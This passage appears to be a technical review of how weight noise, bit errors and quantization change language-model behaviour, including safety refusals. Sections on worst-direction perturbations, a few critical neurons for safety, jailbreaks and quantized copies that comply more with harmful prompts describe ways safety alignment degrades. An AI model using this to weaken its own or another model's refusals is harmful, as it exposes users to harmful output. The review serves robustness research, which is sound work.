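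The second result is probably more reliable. Springer and colleagues trained a separate model to completion for each amount of data, whereas snapshots from a single run differ in the size of the training steps as well as the amount of data. Their finding also agrees with the experiments on image networks described earlier, in which more training data reduced the perturbation a network could tolerate.

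Developers can also widen a basin deliberately. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their 127-million-weight model by adding fresh noise of σ = 0.01 to the weights at every step, which directly penalizes sharpness. When evaluated without noise, this version had a slightly higher loss than an ordinary model (3.11 against 3.05). Noise of σ = 0.035 raised its loss only to 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model.

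### Why scores hold steady while probabilities drift

Even the smallest amount of noise changes a model's probabilities. Under the quadratic approximation, the KL divergence from the original model grows with the square of σ. But many tests score only the model's most likely answer. If noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 70% to 60% and raises that of the second most likely answer from 20% to 30%, always picking the most likely answer still gets the question right.

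When Chen and colleagues used a test that scores likelihoods instead, Qwen2.5's results changed smoothly and the basin disappeared. They argue that this explains the contrast Peng and colleagues saw between safety and capability, because that study judged safety by the text of the replies but capability by likelihoods.

Even a network with no special structure would appear to have a basin on a right-or-wrong test, because a smooth change inside the model can produce a flat score followed by a rapid decline. Suppose an answer changes when noise shifts the gap between the top two scores by more than some margin, and that the shift is Gaussian with a standard deviation proportional to σ. If the margin equals one standard deviation at σ = 0.01, it equals two at 0.005 and five at 0.002. The chance of a changed answer is then about 1 in 3.5 million at σ = 0.002, 2.3% at 0.005 and 16% at 0.01. Over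 520 requests, the expected number of changed answers is practically zero at σ = 0.002, 12 at 0.005 and 83 at 0.01.

This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' observation that easier tests tend to have wider basins, since a model probably answers easy questions with a larger margin. However, Chen and colleagues object that basins are more than a threshold effect, because the wording of replies changes inside them. They asked Qwen2.5 and nine noisy copies of it for a strategy for hacking a government database. The software always chose the most likely next word, so any difference had to come from the noise. All nine copies refused, but the wording varied.

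The noise therefore changed individual words but not the decision to refuse. This is some evidence, from a single request, that the meaning of a reply is more stable than its wording. Refusal is also a coarse measure. A noisy copy could lose most of its margin and still get a perfect safety score, and a second perturbation of the same size might then do far more harm than the first.

### The worst direction

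Random noise almost always misses the directions in which the loss rises steeply. To find one, Chen and colleagues ran training in reverse, adjusting the perturbation to raise the loss as much as possible while keeping the perturbation the same length as the Gaussian noise. In all three models, scores on all four tests collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Those steps were small only by comparison with random noise. In a model with 7 billion weights, even σ = 0.0001 corresponds to a length of about 8. One ordinary fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved Qwen2.5's weights by only 3.14. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a well-aimed step can do, but not how short such a step can be. (Fine-tuning directions, the subject of a later section, mostly fall between random directions and the worst one.)

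A small part of the network may account for most of this vulnerability. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell safe replies from unsafe ones using activity in the model's final layer. They ranked neurons by how closely their outputs lined up with the direction the classifier had learned. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen by this ranking, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case increase in the alignment loss, a measure of how far the model departs from preferred replies. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less.

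### What the width of a basin guarantees

A wide basin does limit the damage in the worst direction, but only for an average over noisy copies. Let S(w) be a test score between 0 and 1 for a model with weights w, and let S̄(w) be its average after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to w. If someone moves the weights by a distance r, in any direction, to a new point w′, then

S̄(w′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(w)) − r/σ).

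Here Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noisy copies of w and w′ form two clouds in weight space. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much, even if the score changes sharply between nearby weights. The theorem comes from earlier work on protecting classifiers against manipulated inputs, and it holds for any score between 0 and 1.

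Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to Qwen2.5's safety score, with σ = 0.003 and an average score of at least 0.9. After a move of 0.001 in the worst possible direction, the theorem guarantees an average score of at least 0.83. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and to 0.02 after a move of 0.01. The shortest fine-tuning run they measured covered a distance of 0.071, at which the theorem guarantees practically nothing. They acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs fall outside the guaranteed region.

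The guarantee weakens over distances of about 0.003, but random noise with the same σ moves the model a distance of 251, which is larger by the factor of √n described earlier.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for the model people normally run, which has no added noise. Its score S(w′) could be zero even if noisy copies of it averaged 0.8. To use the guarantee, an operator would have to add fresh noise to the weights before the model answers, and the guarantee would still hold only on average.

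For ordinary fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues instead conjecture that training meant to improve a model should harm its existing skills less than random noise does, so noise should give an upper limit on the damage. Their own measurements contradict this for perturbations of equal length. Fine-tuning the ordinary 127-million-weight model on web text moved its weights as far as noise with σ = 0.0001 would, and raised its loss on the original training text from 3.05 to 4.90. Random noise had to move the weights more than 200 times as far to do the same damage. The conjecture works better for ranking models, since fine-tuning generally damaged the version trained with noise less too.

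### Harmful answers under weight noise

Noise can weaken safety well before a model breaks down. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama 3 8B and tested it on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Three automatic judges estimated how often the model complied: a classifier built for HarmBench, the safety model Llama Guard 3, and a check for standard refusal phrases. The table also gives average accuracy on 11 general tasks and perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

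| Noise level | Perplexity | General accuracy | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (refusal phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Harmful replies increased with each step up in noise, according to all three judges, with no sign of a flat basin. The percentages are consistent with a set of 300 requests. If there were 300, noise at level 1 added a net 12 harmful replies, according to the HarmBench classifier.

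Stronger noise probably does not explain the difference from the earlier results. Liu and colleagues give no unit for their noise levels, but a standard deviation of 1 would be far larger than the weights, which are typically a few hundredths in size, so the unit is presumably thousandths. If a layer's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, noise at levels 1 to 2 would be 5 to 10% as large as the weights, compared with 25% when Llama 2 gave its virus tutorial.

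The choice of requests probably matters more. Without noise, Llama 3 complied with only 0.4% of AdvBench requests in Peng and colleagues' experiments, which also used a system prompt that stressed safety, and with about a tenth of HarmBench requests in Liu and colleagues' tests. HarmBench therefore probably contains more requests that the model only narrowly refuses, and a little noise is enough to change those replies.

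Noise can also make a model safer if the original complies with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some slightly perturbed copies. Attackers had tuned these prompts to the original weights, so a small change to the weights could stop them from working.

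The judges sometimes give conflicting results. With noise at level 2, the rate of harmful replies from Qwen2 7B fell from 30% to 25% according to the HarmBench classifier, but rose from 31% to 39% according to Llama Guard and from 33% to 40% according to the phrase check. Liu and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama 3 with extra safety training. Raising the noise from level 2 to level 3 nearly tripled its perplexity, to 64. The HarmBench rate fell from 12% to 11%, while the other two rates rose from 11–15% to 32–38%. Some of that rise is probably garbled text that the judges misclassified as compliance.

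Garbled text is less likely to explain the rise in the original Llama 3 at level 1, where perplexity increased only modestly and all three judges agreed. If changes within 5 percentage points count as neutral, level 1 noise is still neutral by every judge's scores, but level 2 noise is not neutral by any of them. These results are compatible with a safety basin on AdvBench, since noise could leave refusals of blatant requests intact while weakening those that the original model gave less firmly.

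## The range of effects of random changes, from improvement to collapse

The distribution of fitness effects gives the share of mutations at each level of harm or benefit. Biologists measure it in addition to mutational robustness, which doesn't show whether non-neutral mutations are fatal, mildly harmful or beneficial. *A Population Genetics-Phylogenetics Approach to Inferring Natural Selection in Coding Sequences* divides these effects into twelve categories, from strongly beneficial to effectively inviable.

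In dengue virus, the distribution of mutations' fitness effects has two peaks, one at lethal and one at neutral. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* classifies 8–12% of mutations as lethal, 25–28% as harmful but not lethal, and 0.5–1.5% as beneficial. The rest, a little over 60%, count as neutral because the experiment could not distinguish their fitness from normal. A more sensitive experiment might show that some of them are not neutral.

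Other organisms have different distributions. *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* estimates that 32% of mutations are strongly harmful and about 20% are effectively neutral at positions where any mutation alters a protein. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* estimates that about 67% of protein-altering mutations in a single protein are harmful. Selection took many generations to remove the harmful ones, so a short test could have mistaken some of them for neutral.

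### Random changes that raise scores

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured the beneficial end of this distribution for language models. They took chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, made 500 to 1,000 copies of each with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.005 on every weight, and tested the copies on reasoning problems. They define solution density as the chance that a random perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

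δ(m) = probability that s(w + d) ≥ s(w) + m,

where s is the test score, w the original weights and d the noise. If a model scores 60% and 120 of its 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density at a margin of 5 percentage points is 0.12.

Density rose with model size at every margin tested. At a margin of zero, the share of copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

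Part of this rise probably occurs because larger models are more robust to noise. The noise had the same σ for every model, and Chen and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model has no clear basin while larger ones have wide basins. A partly broken copy is unlikely to beat the original, so the smallest model would have a low density at this σ even if smaller steps often improved it. The 64% figure is also less striking given that a perturbation that fixed and broke answers equally often would match or beat the original at least half the time.

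Gan and Isola also asked whether the same copies do well on every task. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tests of mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, then calculated how strongly the rankings for each pair of tests were correlated. Their measure of specialization, spectral discordance, is

D = 1 − (average correlation between two different tests).

If every test ranks the copies in the same order, D is 0 and the best copies are generalists. If a copy's rank on one test is unrelated to its rank on the others, D is 1. Values above 1 mean that high ranks on some tests tend to go with low ranks on others. The maximum for seven tests is 7/6, or about 1.17.

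D rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, and that perturbations which help with one task tend to hurt others. But a D close to 1 only shows that the rankings are unrelated, which would also happen if all the copies of a large model were equally good and differed only by chance on each test.

In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue a curve from its first part, then added random noise to the weights of copies. When the training data contained many kinds of curve, the noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them nearly correct. When the data contained only straight lines, the copies hardly differed and nearly all were right. Noise of this size had almost no effect on an untrained network. These results suggest that the variety comes from training, which leaves the network a small weight change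 away from alternative behaviors.

Gan and Isola made use of this variety by scoring up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model on 200 practice questions, keeping the best 50, and combining their answers by vote. This raised the Countdown score of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6%. Some of the gains came from better formatting. With Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, the vote newly solved 12.3% of the questions. On another 19.0%, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form that the automatic checker rejected.

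### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and then looked for the smallest change that produced them. In OLMo 3 7B, adding noise to only one block of layers recovered much of the gain on Countdown. Adding noise to a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

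The researchers then left the weights unchanged. For each "copy", they drew one random number per word in the model's vocabulary and added it to that word's score at every step and for every question. This gave each copy a fixed, arbitrary preference for some words over others. As before, they kept the 50 copies that did best on the practice questions and had them vote.

The table compares results for OLMo 3 7B. In "ordinary sampling", the unchanged model answered each question 50 times with the usual randomness in its word choice, and its most common answer counted as the final one. In "averaged weights", the researchers merged the selected noisy copies into one model.

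| Test | Original | Weight noise and vote | Output bias and vote | Ordinary sampling and vote | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.1% |

In a stricter comparison, with 5,000 copies per method, output bias and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and test. Output bias was better in three and worse in three.

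Voting helps even when no voter is better than the original model. If three voters are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For weaker models, choosing the voters also mattered, because ordinary sampling produced too many wrong answers for a vote to correct.

The best single noisy copy beat the original by 11 percentage points on the practice questions but by only 2.4 on new ones. Luck can produce a gap like this. If scores on 200 questions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good copies will score about 10 points above average. In another check on new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, random noisy copies 69.4%, and the original 67.7%.

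These experiments weaken the claim that the gains depend on task experts near the original weights. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that such experts could still exist and that their own language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights. Their results don't contradict the most important point for inexact copies, that noise too weak to break a model still changes many of its answers.

The output explanation works best for weak noise. Dufour and colleagues approximated the effect of weight noise as a shift in the word scores proportional to σ. This approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice of word at σ = 0.001, but only 25.3% at σ = 0.006. The explanation therefore applies less well to the density measurements, which used σ = 0.005, than to the voting experiments, which used 0.001 to 0.003.

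### Skills and new behaviors in 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on 18 models. For each model they made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and retested those on 64 new questions to reduce the role of luck. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions.

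On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the finalists were experts, or four of the original 300 copies. This percentage counts only finalists, so it is not comparable with Gan and Isola's density, which counts every draw. It varied widely between models, from 3% or less in ten models to 87% in two.

The researchers then searched for nine behaviors that the models did not show by default, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate, acting as a grumpy critic or copying the input. Only 1.3% of the finalists qualified. The search found no expert for French, the pirate or the critic in any of the 18 models.

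Gröger and colleagues showed that the models were capable of these behaviors by training one constant vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal activity, which at least partly produced all of them. They also measured how far they could rescale or rotate that vector before the behavior faded. Random search found no experts for the quarter of cases that tolerated the least change, and found some for 17% of the cases that tolerated the most. Random noise is therefore much more likely to change how well a model performs a task than to give it a consistent new persona, though a search this small would miss anything much rarer than one copy in a few hundred.

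### Changing one block of weights at a time

Biologists often find out what genes do by damaging many of them in turn and looking for changes in the organism, a method called a mutagenesis screen. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) did the same to Llama 2 7B and Zephyr, a chat model of similar size, in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*. They divided each weight matrix into squares of 64 × 64 weights, then mutated one square at a time by setting all 4,096 of its weights to the largest value in the matrix, the smallest, or zero. A mutation counted as silent if the model's output stayed exactly the same.

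Most mutations did not change the output. Llama 2 7B has about 1.6 million squares, and setting each one to either the largest or the smallest value gives 3.2 million possible mutations. On a prompt about the life cycle of the fruit fly, 127,350 of these (about 4%) changed the reply. The share for Zephyr was also about 4%. In most cases, setting a square to zero changed the output far less often than setting it to an extreme value.

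Most mutations that had any effect had a mild one, such as changing one answer out of 21 multiple-choice questions on international law. Hu and colleagues counted a mutation as severe if it made the fruit fly text very different and cut the number of correct answers from 14 to 8 or fewer. They found 421 severe mutations in Llama 2 (about one in 7,500) and 922 in Zephyr (about one in 3,700).

The severe mutations were also tightly clustered. They occurred in only 21 of the 224 matrices in Llama 2 and 14 of the 224 in Zephyr. More than 90% were in particular columns of at most four matrices.

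Whether a mutation was neutral often depended on the test. In one matrix near the end of Zephyr, some mutations badly disrupted descriptive writing, but no mutation in that matrix changed any of the 21 multiple-choice answers. Some damaged copies of Zephyr gave malformed answers to certain questions, but whenever they gave a valid answer, they chose the same option as the original, even when it was wrong. These copies seem to have kept the knowledge but lost the ability to express it reliably.

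A few mutations changed Zephyr's style. Asked about the fruit fly, one copy wrote a poem and another wrote a comic dialogue in which one character wants to become a fly. The poetic copy began 101 of 151 replies with "staring". The best of these "writer" copies gave the same 21 answers as the original and did about as well on programming tasks and a full test of general knowledge, but worse on factual prompts. A developer who checked only the test scores would have classed these mutations as neutral.

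### Single weights that can wreck a model

Some of the damage that Hu and colleagues saw may come from a few weights within a square. Yu and colleagues had earlier identified "super weights", individual weights whose removal makes a language model nearly useless. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the weights at the published positions to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo 1B rose by a factor of 3,663, and that of OLMo 7B rose from 9.59 to 42,024. OLMo 7B's score on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, evidently because picking the most likely of four given answers is much easier than writing text.

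The positions of the critical weights depend little on the prompt. In OLMo 1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in internal activity for all 1,000 text samples. However, when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, they found no measurable effect. A large weight is therefore not always critical, though these models may have critical weights that a search by size would miss.

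Studies of neurons have found similar weak points. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three neurons destroyed the abilities of a model with 72 billion weights, and that all 21 models tested had very small sets of critical neurons. The number of neurons that must be switched off to break a model can vary greatly between models of the same size. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), five were enough to break one 7-billion-weight model that processes images and text, while breaking another took at least 1,200.

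Researchers found these critical weights through targeted searches. If ten of a model's 7 billion weights are critical, changing one weight at random has a 1 in 700 million chance of hitting one of them. Gaussian noise changes every weight, but the known super weights are unusually large, so small noise changes them by only a small fraction. A model can therefore tolerate small noise on all its weights and still collapse when someone deletes a few critical ones.

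### Accidental bit errors

A hardware fault can occur anywhere and can change a number enormously. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) simulated faults in 32-bit calculations. Flipping the top bit of the exponent silently corrupted the output in 23.4% of trials with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2. These rates were 26.5 and 95.8 times those for low-order bits. Flipping the neighboring sign bit did much less harm, because later steps often masked the error.

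Huang and colleagues found that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is more vulnerable to bit flips than the float16 format described earlier. The bfloat16 exponent is longer, so flipping its top bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, compared with 65,536 in float16.

A fault can change a model's wording without changing its conclusion. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a medical model with 8 billion weights on 43 exam questions that it normally answered correctly, flipping one bit at a time in an intermediate sum. Flips in the lower 24 bits had no effect. Flips in the top 8 bits changed the text in 84.9% of trials but the chosen answer in only 5.8%. Part of the reason the answer rarely changed is that the model gave it early, before the error had built up over the rest of the reply.

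Randomly flipping bits in a model's stored weights usually does little, but it occasionally causes a collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a model with 125 million weights, stored at 8 bits each. Each trial flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100, the threshold for a catastrophic failure, in 26 of them. The researchers also found single bits that could each cause such a failure. If one such bit caused each catastrophic failure, the 5.2% failure rate implies that the model had about 180 of them among some 680 million.

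Faults during training can also move the weights without hurting performance. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that had real defects. In pre-training, the weights on defective machines drifted from the correct ones while the loss stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on most of the defective machines also produced models that performed normally, but the loss spiked on some, and in a few cases the weights became completely corrupted.

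### Why robust models still produce varied copies

Changes to large blocks of weights and to stored bits therefore have a distribution of effects somewhat like that of mutations in dengue virus, but many more are neutral and far fewer are lethal. Noise added to all the weights, below the level at which a model breaks down, instead produces a spread of scores around the original, with many small gains and losses.

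An average score can hide this spread. Suppose a noisy copy fixes five answers out of 100 and breaks five others. Its net shift is zero, so it counts as neutral, but its churn, the share of answers that changed either way, is 10%. Another copy with the same score may have changed ten different answers. A model could therefore have a mutational robustness close to 1 even if all its copies behaved differently from one another.

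Selecting among copies is useful only if their differences persist on new prompts. In Dufour and colleagues' experiment, the highest scorer on 200 questions kept little of its advantage, which was mostly luck. Some of Gröger and colleagues' finalists kept their advantage when retested, and Zephyr's poetic copy kept its style across many prompts. Anyone who picks a copy for its test score also gets its other changes, including those the test does not measure.

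## Quantization: rounding the weights to fewer bits

Like the noise in the experiments above, quantization puts a small error into almost every weight. People accept the errors because quantization saves memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes in a typical 4-bit format, small enough to fit on a laptop. Unlike adding noise, rounding the same weights in the same way always produces the same errors. A quantized copy may therefore behave quite differently from the average of many noisy copies.

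### How the rounding works

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits each row of a weight matrix into groups of, say, 64 weights. A 4-bit code can represent 16 values, so the software spaces 16 allowed values evenly from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. If the group runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034, and no weight in the group moves by more than 0.05.

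Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rule as

Q(w) = s · round((w − z)/s) + z,

where s is the spacing and z an offset. With s = 0.1 and z = −0.8, the weight 0.234 gives (0.234 + 0.8)/0.1 = 10.34, which rounds to 10, and Q(w) is −0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 0.2. The file stores the code 10 for this weight, and s and z once for the whole group. If s and z take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits.

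A single extreme weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight in the example were 6.7, the allowed weights would be 0.5 apart. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but take more memory, because each group needs its own s and z. An 8-bit code has 256 possible values, so the allowed weights are 17 times closer together than with 4 bits.

Rounding weights to 4 bits is a large perturbation by the standards of the noise experiments. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the rounding error in two chat models with about 3 billion weights each. In a typical weight matrix, the error was about 9% as large as the weights, probably comparable to the random noise that weakened Llama 3's refusals.

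### Choosing the codes with sample text

Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model to record the inputs each layer receives. They then round the weights in a way that keeps the layer's output, rather than each weight, close to the original.

GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.234 and 0.342 and both of its inputs are usually 1, its sum is usually 0.576. Rounding each weight to the nearest tenth gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.2, add the missing 0.034 to the second, and round the resulting 0.376 to 0.4. The sum is then 0.6, which is much closer to 0.576, although the second weight has moved further from its original value. Kaya measured the same trade-off in Llama 3.2 3B, where the error in the weights was 11.1% of their size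 with GPTQ and 9.3% with round-to-nearest.

AWQ uses the sample text to find the input channels that matter most, then scales up their weights before rounding (tianpan.co, *The Quantization Quality Cliff*, 2026). It scales down the matching inputs to keep the function the same, much like the rescaling symmetry described earlier. For example, doubling the weight 0.234 gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.5. With the input halved, this acts like a weight of 0.25, so the error is 0.016 instead of the 0.034 from rounding 0.234 directly to 0.2.

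### How much rounding a model tolerates

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* tested whether flatness predicts tolerance of rounding, using checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, the researchers reduced the number of allowed weight values until the loss had risen by 0.5. They compared the number of values left at that point with the local learning coefficient λ, the exponent introduced earlier for how fast the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

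The theory behind the comparison treats rounding as placing a grid over weight space. If a grid cell has to be no larger in volume than the region where the loss stays within ε of its minimum, a model with n weights needs roughly

(λ/n) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. A higher λ should therefore require finer rounding. The argument considers only volumes, however, and a cell can be smaller than the region in volume and still stick out of it in a steep direction.

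As predicted, the critical number of values rose almost linearly with λ within each model, with R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, the researchers left out checkpoints that did not follow the line, so the fits cover only part of each training run. Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the critical number against training time gives much the same result as plotting it against λ. The experiment therefore doesn't show that λ predicts anything that training time would not.

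The results for noise were less consistent. Checkpoints with a higher λ mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. When the noise had the same size for every weight, tolerance had no simple relation to λ, probably because the weights change in size during training.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2025) examined more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that rounding did less damage to larger models and to those trained on less text. Small models trained on a lot of text lost the most. Springer and colleagues also found that longer training made small language models less tolerant of noise. The amount of text may not be the cause, since developers usually make each training step smaller near the end of a run, and that could itself make a model more sensitive.

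Most models seem to reach their limit at 2 or 3 bits. According to tianpan.co, quality declines smoothly as precision falls, then collapses at around 3 bits in every model family tested. But the outcome also depends on the method. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated replies from versions of Llama 3.1 8B to 1,067 sensitive questions. They rated 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a copy made with QUIK, a 4-bit method that leaves the most important weights unrounded, and 13.5% for a 2-bit copy made with QUIP#. The share of gibberish and similar errors rose from 0.7% in the original to 6.3% in the QUIP# copy. When a language model did the rating, a 2-bit copy made with another method, AQLM, was rated safer than one of the 4-bit copies.

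Models can also fail at 4 bits. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B was unusable, and Kaya traced the problem to the GPTQ step but no further. When Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the intermediate results of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, its perplexity rose from 7 to 118. More elaborate methods kept it below 10.

### Net shift and churn

Like a noisy copy, a quantized copy can refuse as often as the original and still refuse different requests. If b prompts change from compliance to refusal and c change from refusal to compliance, out of N in total, then

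net shift = (c − b)/N and churn = (b + c)/N.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressing a model often left its accuracy unchanged because answers flipped from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The compressed models were still significantly worse than the originals at writing free-form replies.

The largest study of this kind, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions. Up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the overall scores changed significantly, about equally often in each direction. Averages also hid differences between social groups, with bias rising by up to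 18.6% against some and falling by up to 14.1% against others.

Uncertain answers were the most likely to flip. On most question sets, fewer than 2% of a model's confident answers changed, compared with 10 to 20% of its uncertain ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause. This fits the earlier explanation of basins under random noise, in which an answer changes once the perturbation exceeds the model's margin. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

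Which inputs quantization affects most may depend more on the model than on the quantization method. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Passages of web text that had large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. The study measured the size of the errors, not whether replies became more or less safe.

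Kaya measured how much individual replies change under a perturbation with no net effect, using 8-bit copies of the chat models Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The copies assigned almost exactly the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did, and refusal rates did not shift significantly. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies, respectively, matched the original's word for word, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Running the original weights twice produced identical text, so the software did not cause these differences.

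At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. When the original Llama model chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on only slightly more, 19.4%. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore very weak evidence that quantization had any effect, and experimenters should look for a net shift instead.

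### Rounding error against noise of the same size

Kaya tested for net shifts in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya gave the models harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether a model stops complying once it has begun. In the free start, Kaya gave the models prompts written to get around refusals and let them choose their own first words. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

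Two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. In the forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Of the 562 requests, 68 changed toward harm and 33 away from it. In the free start, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of prompts, down from 45.0%. Of the 400 prompts, 54 changed toward refusal and 13 toward compliance. That is a difference of 41, compared with a typical difference of about 8 (the square root of 67) if each of the 67 changes had been equally likely to go either way. Neither model shifted significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3 4B did not shift significantly in either.

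The size of the Qwen2.5 shift is uncertain. Kaya also rated 800 forced-start replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which version had written them. On those ratings, the estimated shift was 19.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33. Most replies reached the length limit, and Kaya more often counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply before it was cut off.

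The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style as the free-start prompts, so the change was not purely a gain in safety. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before.

To test whether these shifts came from the particular rounding error or would follow from any equally large change to the weights, Kaya built altered models at full precision. If W is the original weight matrix and E is its rounding error, W + E behaves like the 4-bit copy, while W − E moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Kaya also halved and doubled the error, and made six random versions of it for each model. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same overall size in each row.

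The table gives each version's net shift in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more harmful or compliant replies. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, and Q4_K_M is a format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | +6.2 | −10.3 |
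| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Error doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random versions, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | (unusable) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

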